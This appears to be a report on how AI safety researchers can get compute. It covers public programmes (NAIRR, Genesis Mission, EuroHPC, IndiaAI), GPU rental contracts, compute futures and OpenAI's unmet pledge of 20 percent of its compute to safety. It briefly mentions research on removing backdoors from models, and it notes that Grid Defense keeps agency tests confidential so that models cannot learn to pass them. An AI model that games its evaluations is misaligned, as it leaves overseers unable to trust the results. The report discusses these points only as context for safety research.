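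Granted defends this choice, arguing that a shortage of GPUs never held NAIRR back and that researchers at smaller universities mainly lacked an obvious place to apply and someone to ask when a job failed. That is plausible for many of them, but it is hard to reconcile with the cuts to requests, and a better portal would not supply a researcher who wants 160 GPUs at once.

The NAIRR operations center has five years of funding, but NAIRR itself had no permanent legal status as of September, according to MeriTalk, a news site on government technology. Earlier in 2026, a bipartisan group of senators reintroduced a bill that would give it that status.

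### Safety research within NAIRR

Safety was one of NAIRR's main purposes when it began. CSET described the pilot as particularly for research on safe, secure and trustworthy AI. The Department of Energy's *National AI Research Resource Pilot Awards First Round Access to 35 Projects* (2024) listed AI safety, deepfake detection and medical diagnosis among the priorities of the first awards. By 2026 the programme had six research focus areas. One combines AI methods for scientific discovery with better "interpretability, security and trust" (interpretability is the study of how models work internally). The others include laboratory automation and the training of AI workers.

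Some of the compute goes to work that a safety funder would recognise as safety research. Antypas lists a University of Washington project on removing backdoors from models among the pilot's highlights. The project found that the right method depends on how the model was originally trained. But NAIRR has no reserved share for safety like the one the British government gives its institute, so the amount that goes to safety depends on who applies and what the reviewers prefer.

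NAIRR's rules also exclude some safety work. Every user must work from within the United States, and the results must be open. The openness rule is a problem for a group testing whether a model can help someone make a weapon, because a full report of a successful test might be dangerous. Applicants who want only public machines can ask NAIRR to hide their proposals from its company partners. This helps critics of the industry, since a researcher studying OpenAI's models need not show OpenAI the plan.

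NAIRR can provide some model access too, since OpenAI and Anthropic are on its list of suppliers. For research on model internals, NSF separately funds the National Deep Inference Fabric, which Antypas describes as a shared system for probing and altering models with up to a trillion parameters. Research groups therefore don't each have to host such a model. The system works on models with public weights, so it would not have provided the o3 checkpoints that Højmark and colleagues needed.

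### The Genesis Mission pledges

The Genesis Mission, a much larger American programme, aims to speed up science with AI. President Trump launched it in November 2025 under the Department of Energy, which signed agreements with 24 organisations the next month, according to insideHPC's *Genesis Mission* (2025). These were memorandums of understanding, which normally state intentions and create no duty to deliver. In July 2026 the Department of Energy (2026) counted more than $800 million in commitments from partners, which covered compute credits, model access, expertise and direct funding.

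The White House announced another $2.4 billion on 8 October, from eleven companies.

| Company | Pledge | Period, where known |
|---|---|---|
| Nvidia | $1 billion | five years |
| AMD | $500 million | |
| OpenAI | $200 million | |
| Anthropic | $150 million | three years |
| Google | $150 million | |
| AMP, Emerald AI | $100 million each | |
| Amazon Web Services | $50 million | three years |
| Armada, Crusoe, Micron | $50 million each | |

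The pledges consist of credits and tools, not cash. The Vanguard USA points out that the White House's fact sheet gives no delivery period, no breakdown among the more than 15 agencies involved and no explanation of how the dollar values were calculated. Without this information, nobody can convert the $2.4 billion into GPU-hours or tell when a company has fallen behind on its pledge.

Some of the companies have given some details of their pledges. NVIDIA (2026) spreads its $1 billion over five years and divides it among universities, quantum computing and support for cloud companies that serve the government, so only part of the money will reach researchers as compute. It has not announced the proportions. Anthropic's pledge covers three years and includes subscriptions, API credits and training, according to CoinGape's *Anthropic Backs U.S. Genesis Mission With $150 Million to Expand Claude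 AI*. Amazon promised "up to" $50 million over three years, according to MeriTalk's *Tech Giants Commit $2.4B in AI, Computing Resources to Genesis Mission*. Researchers will submit proposals, and Amazon will credit the winners' existing contracts.

These three pledges come to $1.2 billion, half of the total. Spread evenly over their periods, they amount to about $267 million a year, including Nvidia's spending on quantum computing.

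The October total may also overlap with July's, so adding them to get $3.2 billion would be a mistake. Google Cloud (2026) had already committed $40 million in AI tokens and cloud credits at the July summit, and its October pledge of $150 million may or may not include that sum.

The valuation matters most for API credits. Like donated cloud time, they cost the giver little when it has spare capacity, but nearly their full value during a shortage, when they displace paying customers. A company therefore has a reason to deliver credits when demand is low, unless the terms entitle researchers to use them at any time.

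The mission's announced challenges are in fields such as energy, health and space, and no part of the October pledges is set aside for AI safety. A safety group could still benefit by working with a participating agency, though it would probably also work with companies. Wilkinson (2026), in *Tech sector pours $2.4B in AI tools, compute credits for Genesis Mission*, reports that large teams had to include a private partner to apply to a $293 million funding round. Companies took part in more of the first 278 team awards than universities or national laboratories did. That may suit fusion research, but it is awkward for safety researchers who look for flaws in the partner's product.

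### National Compute

National Compute is a new private company that combines capacity from several suppliers into what it calls a grid. Its backers include the cloud companies Vultr and Crusoe, chipmakers and several universities, according to a summary of a Politico report by the Romanian broadcaster Antena 3. Users can buy compute as they need it, reserve capacity for larger projects or connect their own machines. The company wants to assemble 2 gigawatts of computing capacity by 2030 and says 750 megawatts are already allocated. If built, that would power several hundred thousand GPUs.

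The grid combines supply from several providers, whereas a pooled purchase combines demand from several buyers. A researcher who cannot get 64 GPUs from one provider might get them from another through the same account, or perhaps get 32 from each if the experiment can run in two places. This reduces the time spent searching and makes use of scattered spare machines. It helps much less when every provider has sold out, as in spring 2026, unless the company has reserved capacity in advance.

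According to Antena 3, National Compute planned to give $100 million in credits to the Genesis Mission. The White House list omits the company but includes $100 million from AMP, so the two may be the same donor under different names. National Compute also promised each public-sector user $100 in credits. At Nebius's on-demand price of $4.50 an hour, that buys about 22 hours on one H100, enough to try the service but not to do a study.

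One part of the project, a programme called Grid Defense, is directly about safety. It lets government agencies test AI models before deciding whether to use them, with the help of an AI agent that runs on the grid. Each agency sets its own tests and keeps them confidential, partly so that models cannot learn to pass them. Researchers receive anonymised results. The developers then decide for themselves whether to release a model, so a bad result has no automatic consequence. A few agencies had early access from June 2026, and in October the company began letting other government users, students and university staff request access.

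Anjney Midha, a co-founder, calls this continuous, large-scale monitoring of the alignment of frontier models. That may overstate what the programme can do, because it depends on the cooperation of the developers it monitors. Still, outside researchers who lack the GPUs to run the tests themselves could learn something from a steady supply of results.

### Regional hubs

NSF is also paying universities to form compute pools. In August 2026 it announced a $100 million programme of state and regional hubs, which bring together universities, local governments, companies and philanthropies. According to Granted, NSF will make about ten awards of $4 million to $12 million each over five years, with at most one per state or region. The grants pay for coordination and training, and the members must supply the compute. Applications closed on 4 November.

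An average hub would get about $2 million a year. If it spent half of that on staff who negotiate with suppliers, it could have the purchasing expertise that ten separate research groups lack. Its members would still need a budget for the GPUs.

Other regional groups formed around the same time. More than 14 universities in ten southeastern states launched a consortium in October to build and share large computing systems, and five universities in the Carolinas started a smaller hub, according to The Vanguard USA. The same day, universities, companies and the state of Georgia announced $1 billion for scientific computing and training. None of them is specifically for safety research, but a safety team at a member university might win a share of a regional machine more easily than a share of a national one, because it would compete with fewer applicants and could help write the admission rules.

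### India's tender

India's government rents GPUs from companies and subsidises their users. In March 2024 the cabinet approved the IndiaAI Mission with a budget of 103.7 billion rupees (about $1.25 billion) over five years. It assigned 44 percent of that to compute and set an initial target of 10,000 GPUs.

That August the mission invited companies to bid to supply GPU time. The lowest bid for each type of GPU became the common price, and other bidders could join if they matched it. Researchers, start-ups and public bodies apply to the mission for time on the approved machines, and the government pays up to 40 percent of the cost.

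In January 2025 the government announced that bidders had offered more than 18,000 GPUs, exceeding the target. A second round that May raised the total to about 34,000, and by the autumn it was above 38,000. The average price to users after the subsidy was about 67 rupees (78 cents) an hour. That average covers several kinds of chip, so it can't be compared directly with H100 prices at the time.

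Those totals count GPUs that companies have agreed to supply. Some may still be on order, and others may be installed but idle because no approved project needs them that month. Researchers benefit only from the GPUs in use, so a tender should publish the number agreed, the number installed and the number in use.

Asking every supplier to match the lowest bid gets users a good price, but it weakens suppliers' incentive to deliver when market prices rise. If the subsidy covers the full 40 percent and the user pays 67 rupees an hour, the supplier receives about 112 rupees ($1.30). Suppose the supplier could rent the same machine elsewhere for $2.40, the middle of the April 2026 range for an H100. It would forgo $1.10 for every hour it delivered to the scheme, so a penalty for late supply would have to exceed that amount to make delivery worthwhile. Repeated bidding rounds help because new suppliers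 can enter at newer prices, but they leave the government with less protection against price rises.

The scheme's biggest allocations have served industrial policy. In April 2025 the government chose the start-up Sarvam to build an Indian language model and promised it about 4,000 GPUs for six months. That comes to about 17.5 million GPU-hours, enough for almost 900 runs like those of Tice and colleagues.

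The mission set aside about 205 million rupees ($2.5 million), or 0.2 percent of its budget, for "safe and trusted" AI. The government also announced an AI safety institute in January 2025, organised as a network of universities and other bodies. Indian safety researchers can apply for subsidised GPUs like anyone else, at an average price of 78 cents an hour. At that price, $40,000 would buy about 51,000 hours, more than twice as many as it would have bought on a one-year H100 contract in October 2025, though not all of the hours would be on H100s.

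### Europe's jointly owned supercomputers

European governments jointly own supercomputers through the EuroHPC Joint Undertaking, a public body that buys the machines and shares out time on them. *Compute for Good* (Bas and Acelas, 2024) puts its budget for 2021 to 2027 at about €7 billion. The European Union provides €3 billion, the participating countries a similar amount and private members €900 million. Thirty-five states participated in 2024, including eight outside the EU.

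For each of the largest machines, the EU pays up to half the purchase price, and the host country or a group of countries pays the rest. The EU gets machine time in proportion to its share of the cost, and EuroHPC allocates that time through open calls. The other contributing countries allocate their time under their own rules. A small country can therefore get time on a machine it could not have bought alone.

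EuroHPC also limits how much time each kind of project can take. According to Bas and Acelas, very large projects could use up to 50 percent of the time on the biggest machines, and regular projects up to 70 percent on all of them. The caps overlap, so EuroHPC can move time between categories as demand changes. A newer category for AI and data-heavy work, mainly by companies and public bodies, could take up to 20 percent of the time on machines with AI chips. Small allocations, for testing and adapting code, could take up to 5 percent.

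Few AI researchers had received large EuroHPC allocations when Bas and Acelas wrote. From 2021 to September 2023, EuroHPC received 120 applications related to AI, 90 of them for small test allocations. Of the 30 larger requests, eight had led to running projects. Demand has surely grown since, because these figures mostly predate the rush to train language models and EuroHPC's decision to put €2.1 billion into AI.

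JUPITER, in Jülich, Germany, is the largest machine in the 2024 plans, with about 24,000 Nvidia GH200 chips, the same type as in Isambard-AI. If it ran continuously, it could supply about 210 million chip-hours a year, and 1 percent of that would cover around 100 runs like those of Tice and colleagues. But Bas and Acelas thought EuroHPC could not help European companies catch up with the frontier developers. Meta alone planned to have the equivalent of 600,000 H100s by the end of 2024, and EuroHPC exists to serve many users, so no company could have a whole machine for months.

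Bas and Acelas concluded that EuroHPC's machines would do more good in research that companies neglect, including safety. They proposed a compute fund that the EU's AI Office, which oversees the rules for general-purpose models, could spend at its own discretion on research and on testing frontier systems. They also wanted EuroHPC to lower the minimum size of AI projects so that small groups could apply for exploratory work. Bas and Acelas write for an organisation that works on global catastrophic risks, so they have an interest in the conclusion, but the fund would solve a real problem because the AI Office cannot wait for the next open call when it has to test a new model within weeks.

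Large public supercomputers often arrive late. EuroHPC cancelled its first tender for MareNostrum 5, in Barcelona, in 2021, and the machine opened in December 2023. EuroHPC expected JUPITER in 2024, but it officially opened in September 2025. By then Nvidia was already selling the next generation of chips. When a supercomputer is late, its users wait longer and then get a machine that is closer to being out of date. Time on other machines can cover part of the gap, but this lengthens the queue for everyone else.

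### Who bears the risks

Under each of these arrangements, someone has to pay if GPU prices rise, machines arrive late or capacity stands idle. The full contracts for several of the programmes are not public, so the table is based on how each arrangement works and leaves out any special terms.

| Arrangement | Price rises | Delay | Idle capacity |
|---|---|---|---|
| NAIRR, public machines | government, when it buys replacements | researchers | government |
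| NAIRR, gifts in GPU-hours | donor | researchers | donor |
| Genesis Mission credits | researchers | researchers | donor |
| National Compute, pay per use | users | users | company and its suppliers |
| Regional hubs | members | members | members |
| IndiaAI tender | suppliers, while the common price holds | users, unless penalties apply | suppliers |
| EuroHPC | governments, until purchase | users and governments | governments |

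Researchers bear the delay in almost every row. A government that buys a late machine can at least withhold payment, and India's government can also turn to another approved supplier. Researchers who get free hours have no payment to recover and usually no contract with the supplier, even if they lose a year of doctoral work that they had planned around those hours.

Idle capacity is less of a burden for donors than it appears from the table, because an unspent credit costs a company almost nothing and can still count towards its announced pledge. Owners, however, have already paid for the chips and must keep paying for the building and staff, so EuroHPC and the American centres have a strong reason to fill their machines. A safety group with small jobs ready to run at short notice could offer to use the idle time, which would cost the owner little more than electricity.

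## Rental contracts in the 2026 GPU market

A pool that cannot get free time on a public machine has to rent GPUs commercially, and its members need a contract that covers late delivery, idle machines and price changes. The biggest GPU rentals of 2026 were between AI developers and their suppliers. Several of those companies sold shares to the public that year and had to disclose some of the terms.

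### How a large rental works

Suppose a pool wants 128 H100s for one year. That is about 1.12 million GPU-hours, so at $2.40 per GPU-hour the contract costs about $2.7 million.

The pool first reserves the GPUs by agreeing with the seller on a number, a type of chip and a term. The seller then sets aside machines it already has or uses the signed contract to justify buying them. CoreWeave, which specialises in renting out GPUs, buys and installs chips based on its customers' commitments, according to chrisgmartin in *Section C · Commercial*. Its customers can often get an option to renew or to move to newer chips, but have little freedom to change the configuration.

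The seller may also want a prepayment. If it asks for 20 percent, the pool pays about $540,000 before anyone runs an experiment. With the prepayment, the seller needs to borrow less and loses less if the pool runs out of money. But if the seller goes bankrupt before the machines are ready, the pool may have to claim its prepayment alongside the other creditors.

The effect of a late start depends on whether the contract has a fixed end date or a fixed length. If the machines arrive a month late and the end date is fixed, the pool loses about 93,000 GPU-hours. If the length is fixed, the pool gets all its hours, though perhaps after the deadline they were meant for.

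If the contract is take-or-pay and the members use only 60 percent of the hours, each hour they use costs $4.00 instead of $2.40. If the contract allows resale and the pool can sell the unused 40 percent at $2 an hour, it would recover about $900,000, and each hour used would cost $2.67. Without a right to resell, the machines sit idle during the unused hours or the pool gives that time away to its own members.

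Sellers usually promise a level of uptime, the share of time that the machines work. A promise of 99 percent allows about 88 hours of failure a year, but it matters whether the contract measures uptime by individual machine or for the whole cluster. The pool's 128 GPUs would normally sit in 16 machines with eight GPUs each. If one machine breaks, 94 percent of the GPUs still work, but a training run that needs all 16 machines stops. If the seller misses the promised level, it usually gives a credit on a later bill, which does little to make up for a lost week of work.

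Finally, the contract sets out who can end it and when. Most contracts let a customer leave if the seller commits a serious breach and does not fix it. Some also let either side leave for any reason after giving notice, which makes the remaining years of the contract much less certain.

### CoreWeave's longer terms

CoreWeave borrows to buy GPUs and repays its lenders with revenue from customer contracts, so it has a strong reason to want long contracts. *CoreWeave's Contract Machine*, by Electron Economics, reports that multi-year take-or-pay contracts brought in 96 to 98 percent of CoreWeave's revenue in 2024 and 2025. These contracts set either a fixed hourly price or a formula for calculating one.

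CoreWeave's average contract length rose from four years to five during 2025, according to its *2025 Annual Report*. *CoreWeave 2026 Compute Capacity Sold Out* reports that customers were by then mostly signing for five or six years, up from about three two years earlier, and that the company had little 2026 capacity left. CoreWeave also raised its prices by about 20 percent, according to a Wall Street Journal report that AllMind AI summarises.

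A five-year contract is a long commitment for a research pool. At $2.40 an hour, 128 H100s would cost about $13.5 million over five years. In the last year, the pool would still be paying the 2026 price for a chip that went on sale in 2022. Few charities know what their grantees will need in 2031, or whether they will still have grantees then.

CoreWeave is not more flexible because it would still have to pay its debts and leases if its customers left. Fortune (2025) reported that in November 2025 the company owed $14 billion and had paid $311 million in interest in one quarter, nearly three times as much as a year earlier. It had also agreed to pay $34 billion on leases that had not yet begun.

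Shorter terms may be getting easier to find. In August 2026 CoreWeave took out a $2.6 billion loan that runs for about five years, although the customer contracts behind it average only about three. According to The Energy Mag's *CoreWeave Closes $2.6 Billion AI Loan at Wider Spread* (2026), the lenders accepted the risk that customers would not renew, which they had largely avoided in earlier loans. CoreWeave said the loan would help it offer the shorter contracts that corporate customers prefer, and that it could charge more for them. A pool that wants one year instead of five will therefore probably pay more per hour.

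### Anthropic's take-or-pay contracts

Large customers accept long commitments too. In September 2026 Reuters saw a confidential prospectus in which Anthropic told investors it expected to spend at least $518 billion on computing infrastructure over about a decade. About 80 percent of that was either unavoidable or owed regardless of use, according to the Reuters report carried by CNA, *Anthropic's $518 billion AI buildout hinges largely on deals*. The table adds the later figure for SpaceX, from the prospectus Anthropic published in October.

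| Anthropic's supplier | Amount | Last payments | How Anthropic can get out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google | $111.1 billion | July 2033 | pays any difference if it spends less |
| Amazon | $110 billion | April 2036 | similar to Google |
| Microsoft | $31.4 billion | May 2033 | only if Microsoft commits a material breach and does not fix it |
| Broadcom-related equipment leases | $161.2 billion | not stated | largely only after a default |
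| SpaceX | up to $120.5 billion | 2029 | 90 days' notice, after an initial period |

The first four rows add up to $413.7 billion, or 80 percent of the September total. The Google and Amazon commitments are for spending, so they guarantee those companies revenue but do not guarantee Anthropic a set number of GPU-hours. That number depends on prices and delivery terms that Anthropic has not disclosed.

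These commitments make sense if compute is scarce, as Anthropic expects it to be. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic's IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (2026) reports that the company told investors the supply of compute would be the main limit on AI, and that it buys capacity 12 to 18 months ahead. IBTimes UK's *'Misanthropic and Evil'* reported that its commitments had reached about $900.9 billion by 10 November, nearly all for computing and infrastructure. A pool that waits for its grant to arrive before requesting GPUs is competing with customers who ordered a year or more earlier.

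Observer's *Dario Amodei’s $518 Billion Bet Gives AI’s Infrastructure Leaders the Upper Hand* (2026) quotes a venture investor who calls the executives selling this capacity the biggest guaranteed winners. But they still have to build the capacity, and their profits depend on what that costs.

### The SpaceX contract

Anthropic's contract with SpaceX is much easier to leave. On 6 May 2026 Anthropic announced that it would use all of Colossus 1, a data centre in Memphis with more than 220,000 Nvidia GPUs. SpaceX owned it through its AI subsidiary, formerly xAI, which competes with Anthropic. The company had built Colossus 1 to train its model, Grok, but did not need all of it for Grok, according to Fortune (2026).

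Two weeks later SpaceX disclosed the terms in the prospectus for its share sale. Anthropic agreed to pay a reduced fee in May and June, while the capacity came online, and then $1.25 billion a month until May 2029 (quoted in Willison, 2026). Either party could end the agreements on 90 days' notice. Bloomberg's *Anthropic to Pay SpaceX Nearly $45 Billion for Computing Deal* (2026) calculated its total by multiplying the monthly fee over the full term.

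The fee covered about 325,000 GPUs in two data centres, according to *SpaceX-Aktie vor Mega-Rally*. If the GPUs run all the time, the average price across several types of chip is about $5.27 per GPU-hour.

On 28 May Elon Musk wrote that SpaceX's lease of the data centres to Anthropic was for 180 days, after which either side could cancel on 90 days' notice. He said SpaceX had asked for the short term because it "might need it back at some point" if compute became very scarce. He also promised not to leave Anthropic stranded, according to CNA's *Musk says SpaceX did not commit to long-term Colossus lease with Anthropic*.

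SpaceX added the guaranteed period to its prospectus after investors complained that it was missing, according to Campbell's *Elon Musk's Very Loud IPO Quiet Period*. Stocktwits' *Elon Musk Says Anthropic-SpaceX Deal Is Short-Term* reports that, under the amended wording, neither side could end the agreements during the first three months. Three months plus 90 days' notice is about 180 days, which fits Musk's description. At the full fee, that period would cost $7.5 billion, about a sixth of the $45 billion in the headlines.

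The right to reclaim the GPUs is thus an ordinary termination clause, and SpaceX does not have to show that it needs them. SpaceX told investors in the same prospectus that it needed far more AI chips than it had. A supplier that trains its own models may want its GPUs back when everyone else is also short of them.

A clause like this also weakens the fixed price. Suppose a pool rents H100s for three years at $2.40 an hour, and either side can leave on 90 days' notice. The seller can give notice and find another customer if the market price rises to $4.50, and the pool can leave if it falls to $1.50. The pool can therefore effectively count on the agreed price for only the next 90 days. Musk made a similar point about the Anthropic lease, which he thought might continue at a lower, equal or higher price.

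Anthropic accepted this risk and then increased its order. Its October prospectus put the possible total at $120.5 billion and the monthly fee at about $3.1 billion once all the capacity had arrived, which it expected in December 2026. The initial periods end in January and March 2027. Either side can then give 90 days' notice, so the earliest end dates are around late April and late June, according to Infobae's *Anthropic pagará hasta USD 120.500 millones a SpaceX por cómputo* (2026). Anthropic's firm commitment from December to the end of June is at most about $22 billion.

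Anthropic can tolerate such a short guarantee because it has other suppliers and is adding more, whereas a pool with one supplier would have nowhere to move its experiments. Cape Fear Advisors, in *SpaceX, Adding It Up*, noted in July that Anthropic had arranged for large amounts of AMD chips in 2027 and had signed a 20-year lease with the data centre company TeraWulf. The firm argued that Anthropic would first use the capacity it owned or had already paid for, and would drop the SpaceX rental when it no longer needed it.

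### Late delivery

In June 2026 Google agreed to pay SpaceX $920 million a month from October 2026 to June 2029 for about 110,000 GPUs and related equipment. SpaceX had until 30 September to deliver them, plus a one-month grace period. If the delivery was still incomplete after that, Google could end the contract or keep what had arrived and pay a proportionally lower fee. Either side could leave on 90 days' notice after 31 December.

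If SpaceX had delivered only 80,000 of the GPUs, for example, Google could have kept them for about $669 million a month. It would not have paid for the missing 30,000, but the reduction would not have covered any extra cost of replacing them.

The same remedy could leave a pool worse off. Suppose a seller owes a pool 100,000 hours at $2.40 and delivers 70,000. The pool saves $72,000 on the missing hours. If the market price has risen to $4.50, replacing them costs $135,000, so the pool must find another $63,000 or cancel some experiments. Meanwhile, the seller can rent its remaining machines to someone else at the higher price.

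Cape Fear Advisors inferred that much of Google's capacity did not exist when the companies signed, reasoning that a seller with 110,000 GPUs already running would have charged the full fee at once instead of giving up about $2.76 billion over three months. The inference is plausible but not conclusive, because sellers also offer discounts while customers move their work onto a new system. SpaceX later named new cloud contracts as one reason for growth in its AI business, which had revenue of $7.56 billion in the third quarter, but this does not show that every GPU arrived by the deadline.

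Google described its deal with SpaceX as temporary capacity to cover unexpectedly high demand for its AI agents, according to The Straits Times' *SpaceX inks $38.7 billion computing power deal with Google* (2026). The value in the title is in Singapore dollars. A buyer with a temporary need has little use for machines that arrive six months late, so the right to end the contract is worth more to it than a refund.

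In November 2025, CoreWeave's chief executive, Michael Intrator, told investors that an outside data centre developer was behind schedule and that the delay would reduce CoreWeave's fourth-quarter revenue. The affected customer agreed to a later delivery schedule and a later end date, so CoreWeave kept the full value of the contract and the customer would still get its full term. The same delay could make the GPUs useless to a doctoral student or a team testing a model before its release.

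The delay also began with a company the customer had probably never dealt with. Even with chips and staff ready, CoreWeave cannot deliver if someone else has not finished the building or connected the power. A pool that asks a seller only about its GPU supply can miss the most likely cause of a late start.

### Too much compute

A pool can also end up with GPUs it does not need. In late November SemiAnalysis told its clients that Anthropic would not renew its rental of a SpaceX cluster of about 50,000 H200s. SpaceX had begun looking for a new tenant from early 2027 at about $5 per GPU-hour, according to 钛媒体's *SpaceX被曝下调Blackwell芯片租金最高约35%，并低价转租Anthropic退还的H200芯片*. That was about 23 percent below what H200s were renting for that week, which implies a market price of about $6.50.

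This is weak evidence that Anthropic had bought too much, although some of the coverage treated it as a sign of that. Anthropic was more than doubling its monthly payments to SpaceX at the time, so it may have been replacing older chips with newer ones. The $5 rate was also close to the average in the original contract, so it was not a distress price. The reported timing is a little odd, because SpaceX could hand over the cluster before late April only if that cluster had a separate term or the companies agreed to end the rental early.

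Because Anthropic had the right to return the H200s, SpaceX had to look for a new tenant and accept whatever price it could get. Under a take-or-pay contract, Anthropic would have had to keep paying, and even with a right to resell, it would have recovered only part of the cost. At the reported prices, a buyer that had committed to pay $6.50 per GPU-hour and resold all 50,000 GPUs at $5 would lose about $55 million a month.

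SpaceX is a clearer case of a developer with compute to spare. It built Colossus 1 for Grok, could not fill it and rented it out. It was lucky to have the surplus in a year of shortage, when Anthropic was willing to take the whole data centre within weeks. A research pool with spare GPUs may be selling when other buyers have also overestimated their needs.

Returned clusters are an opportunity for a pool with cash. At $5 an hour, $20 million buys 4 million H200-hours, or about 457 GPUs running for a year. The chips already exist, so the pool would not have to wait for construction. SpaceX might prefer one tenant for all 50,000 GPUs, but it also rents out small clusters, and a pool could ask for part of what a larger customer leaves.

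### Compute futures

A buyer can also protect itself against price changes without reserving any machines. In a compute future, two parties agree today on a price for GPU-hours at a later date. On that date, the exchange compares the agreed price with a published index of rental prices, and one party pays the other the difference in cash, so neither has to deliver a GPU.

Suppose a pool expects to rent 100,000 H100-hours in six months and buys futures for that amount at $3 an hour. If the index and the rental price both rise to $4.50, the pool pays $450,000 for its GPUs and receives $150,000 from the futures. If both fall to $2, it pays $200,000 for the GPUs and loses $100,000 on the futures. Either way, its total cost is $300,000.

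A futures hedge works only if the index follows the price the pool pays. If *F* is the futures price, *I* the index when the contract ends and *R* the pool's rental price, each hour costs *R* − (*I* − *F*), which equals *F* + (*R* − *I*). The pool has fixed *F* but still bears any gap between *R* and *I*.

That gap could have been large in early 2026. Between October 2025 and March 2026, the price of one-year H100 contracts rose by 65 cents an hour, while SemiAnalysis's composite index fell by 4 cents. A pool that had bought futures on that index in October to cover 100,000 hours would have paid $65,000 more for its GPUs and lost another $4,000 on the futures. A future based on one-year contracts would have worked much better, but many of those prices are private, so someone has to collect them by survey.

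Futures also require cash before they pay out. The exchange normally collects a deposit and then settles gains and losses every day. If the futures price dropped by $1 soon after the pool bought, the pool would have to pay $100,000 immediately, but the matching saving on its GPUs would come months later. A charity with small reserves could have to close a sensible hedge early because it couldn't make the payments.

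CME Group and Intercontinental Exchange (ICE), two of the largest operators of futures exchanges, have taken up the idea. An American exchange can list a new contract in two ways. It can certify to the Commodity Futures Trading Commission, the federal regulator, that the contract complies with the law and list it as soon as the next business day, or it can ask for the commission's approval first, which normally takes weeks. The law requires that a contract not be easy to manipulate, which is a concern for an index of a market with a few very large sellers. Neither route ensures enough trading for a pool to buy the contract at a fair price.

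Even a future that tracked GPU rental prices perfectly would pay out in cash, which would not have secured any GPUs for a pool during the shortage of spring 2026. To get both the GPUs and a predictable cost, a pool could reserve GPUs at the market price on the delivery date and buy futures to offset changes in that price. A fixed-volume contract provides both on its own, as long as the seller cannot cancel it when prices rise.

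## OpenAI's promise of 20 percent of its compute to safety

A promise of compute can also come without a contract. On 5 July 2023, OpenAI announced a Superalignment team to look for ways to control AI systems much smarter than people, and promised a fifth of its compute to the work. It disbanded the team ten months later. People who knew the team's work said it had never received close to a fifth.

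### The wording

OpenAI promised "20% of the compute we've secured to date over the next four years" in *Introducing Superalignment* (2023). The words "to date" fix the amount as of July 2023, so OpenAI did not owe a share of anything it bought later. But "secured" could mean only the GPUs it was already using, or also those it had ordered. If OpenAI had, for example, 100,000 GPUs running and another 200,000 on order, a fifth would be 20,000 under the first reading and 60,000 under the second.

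OpenAI also didn't say how it would measure compute. If half of a company's GPUs are A100s and half are H100s, which are about three times as fast, a team that gets 20 percent of the GPUs, all A100s, has only about 10 percent of the computing power.

The schedule was unclear even to the team. *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power* (Kahn, 2024) cites a source who said nobody had explained whether the team would get 20 percent in each of the four years, 5 percent a year, or 1 or 2 percent a year for the first three years and most of the total in the last.

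OpenAI's announcement was also unclear about who would get the compute. OpenAI first linked it to the new team, but later dedicated it to the problem of superintelligence alignment and said it expected many teams to contribute. Under the second description, OpenAI could count compute that any team used on the problem toward the 20 percent. It could not fairly count compute used for its ordinary safety work on ChatGPT, because it described the new team's work as an addition to that work.

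Looser versions of the promise soon spread. Jan Leike, who led the team with OpenAI's chief scientist, Ilya Sutskever, wrote that "20% of compute is not a small amount", according to AIwire's *OpenAI Launches Alignment Initiative Aimed at Mitigating ‘Superintelligent’ AI* (2023). The South China Morning Post left out "to date", so readers could easily have thought that the compute for safety would grow with the company.

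OpenAI made the promise in a blog post, with no buyer, delivery schedule or penalty. If the compute didn't arrive, the Superalignment team could only ask its managers again, whereas a customer renting GPUs could withhold payment or sue.

### What the team received

About six people familiar with the team told Kahn that it got its compute through OpenAI's normal budget, which the company reassessed every quarter. Researchers could request extra "flex" compute between budget meetings, but OpenAI's leaders routinely turned the team down. The team published experiments in which a weaker model supervised a stronger one, but one source said the shortage of compute held back its more ambitious ideas.

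The sources were anonymous, and OpenAI did not respond to Kahn's questions. But Leike gave a similar account under his own name when he resigned in May 2024, writing that his team had sometimes been "struggling for compute". Tech Brew's summary of a later New Yorker investigation puts the team's share of compute at around 1 to 2 percent, on OpenAI's oldest hardware.

Five of Kahn's sources said the team's trouble getting compute got worse after November 2023, when Sutskever voted to fire the chief executive, Sam Altman, who soon returned. Another said the trouble had existed from the start. Sutskever never came back to work, so the team lost the only person with enough influence to argue for its share. A signed contract would make a pool less vulnerable to a change of management at its supplier.

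OpenAI disbanded the team of about 25 within days of the two leaders' departures and moved the remaining members to other teams. By that August, several more safety researchers had left the company, including Collin Burns, Jeffrey Wu and the cofounder John Schulman, according to Fortune (2024).

Five American senators also asked, in a letter published by Senator Brian Schatz's office (2024), whether OpenAI would honour its commitment to dedicate "20 percent of its computing resources" to AI safety research. OpenAI had promised less than that. It replied that it would keep its promise, which BNN Bloomberg (2024) summarised as 20 percent for "safety-related research over multiple years". This version is easier to meet than the original pledge because it covers more kinds of research and has no clear deadline.

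The evidence that OpenAI refused the team compute is strong, but it is harder to show that OpenAI broke its promise as written. The four years do not end until July 2027, and a schedule that left most of the compute to the last year could provide only 1 or 2 percent in the first.

### A fixed amount in a growing fleet

Suppose OpenAI had 100 units of compute in July 2023, so that a fifth was 20 units, and that total then tripled every year. Tripling is realistic for at least one year, judging by a headline about OpenAI's capacity in Storyboard18's *OpenAI shifts focus from AI demos to everyday use in 2026 strategy*. The table shows the safety work's share of OpenAI's total compute in each year under the three schedules the team had considered possible.

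| Year | Fleet, in units | 20 units every year | 5 units every year | 2 units for three years, then 14 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 100 | 20% | 5% | 2% |
| Second | 300 | 6.7% | 1.7% | 0.7% |
| Third | 900 | 2.2% | 0.6% | 0.2% |
| Fourth | 2,700 | 0.7% | 0.2% | 0.5% |

If the fleet grows by a factor *g* each year, a fixed amount of compute that starts at 20 percent of the fleet falls to 20%/*g*<sup>*t*</sup> of it after *t* years. A promise of 20 percent of each year's fleet would instead come to 540 units in the fourth year, 27 times the largest amount in the table.

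OpenAI could still keep such a promise at the last minute, using a small share of its fourth-year compute. The most generous schedule would require the equivalent of 80 units running for a year, which the fourth-year fleet could supply in about 11 days. The other two would require 20, which it could supply in less than three days. The researchers would get all their compute, but up to four years late.

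A pool that buys a fixed number of GPU-hours has the same problem if its members' experiments must grow with frontier models. It could ask for a share of the seller's capacity instead, but few sellers would agree to an obligation that grows every time they buy more chips.

### How developers divide their compute

A developer needs compute to train new models, run research experiments and serve customers. *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Larsen and Dean, 2026) gives an invented example in which 64 percent goes to research and development that makes models more capable, 19 percent to customers, 4 percent to programs that screen for misuse and 4 percent to other research, including safety. Another 7 percent is idle. The real shares differ between companies and can change quickly.

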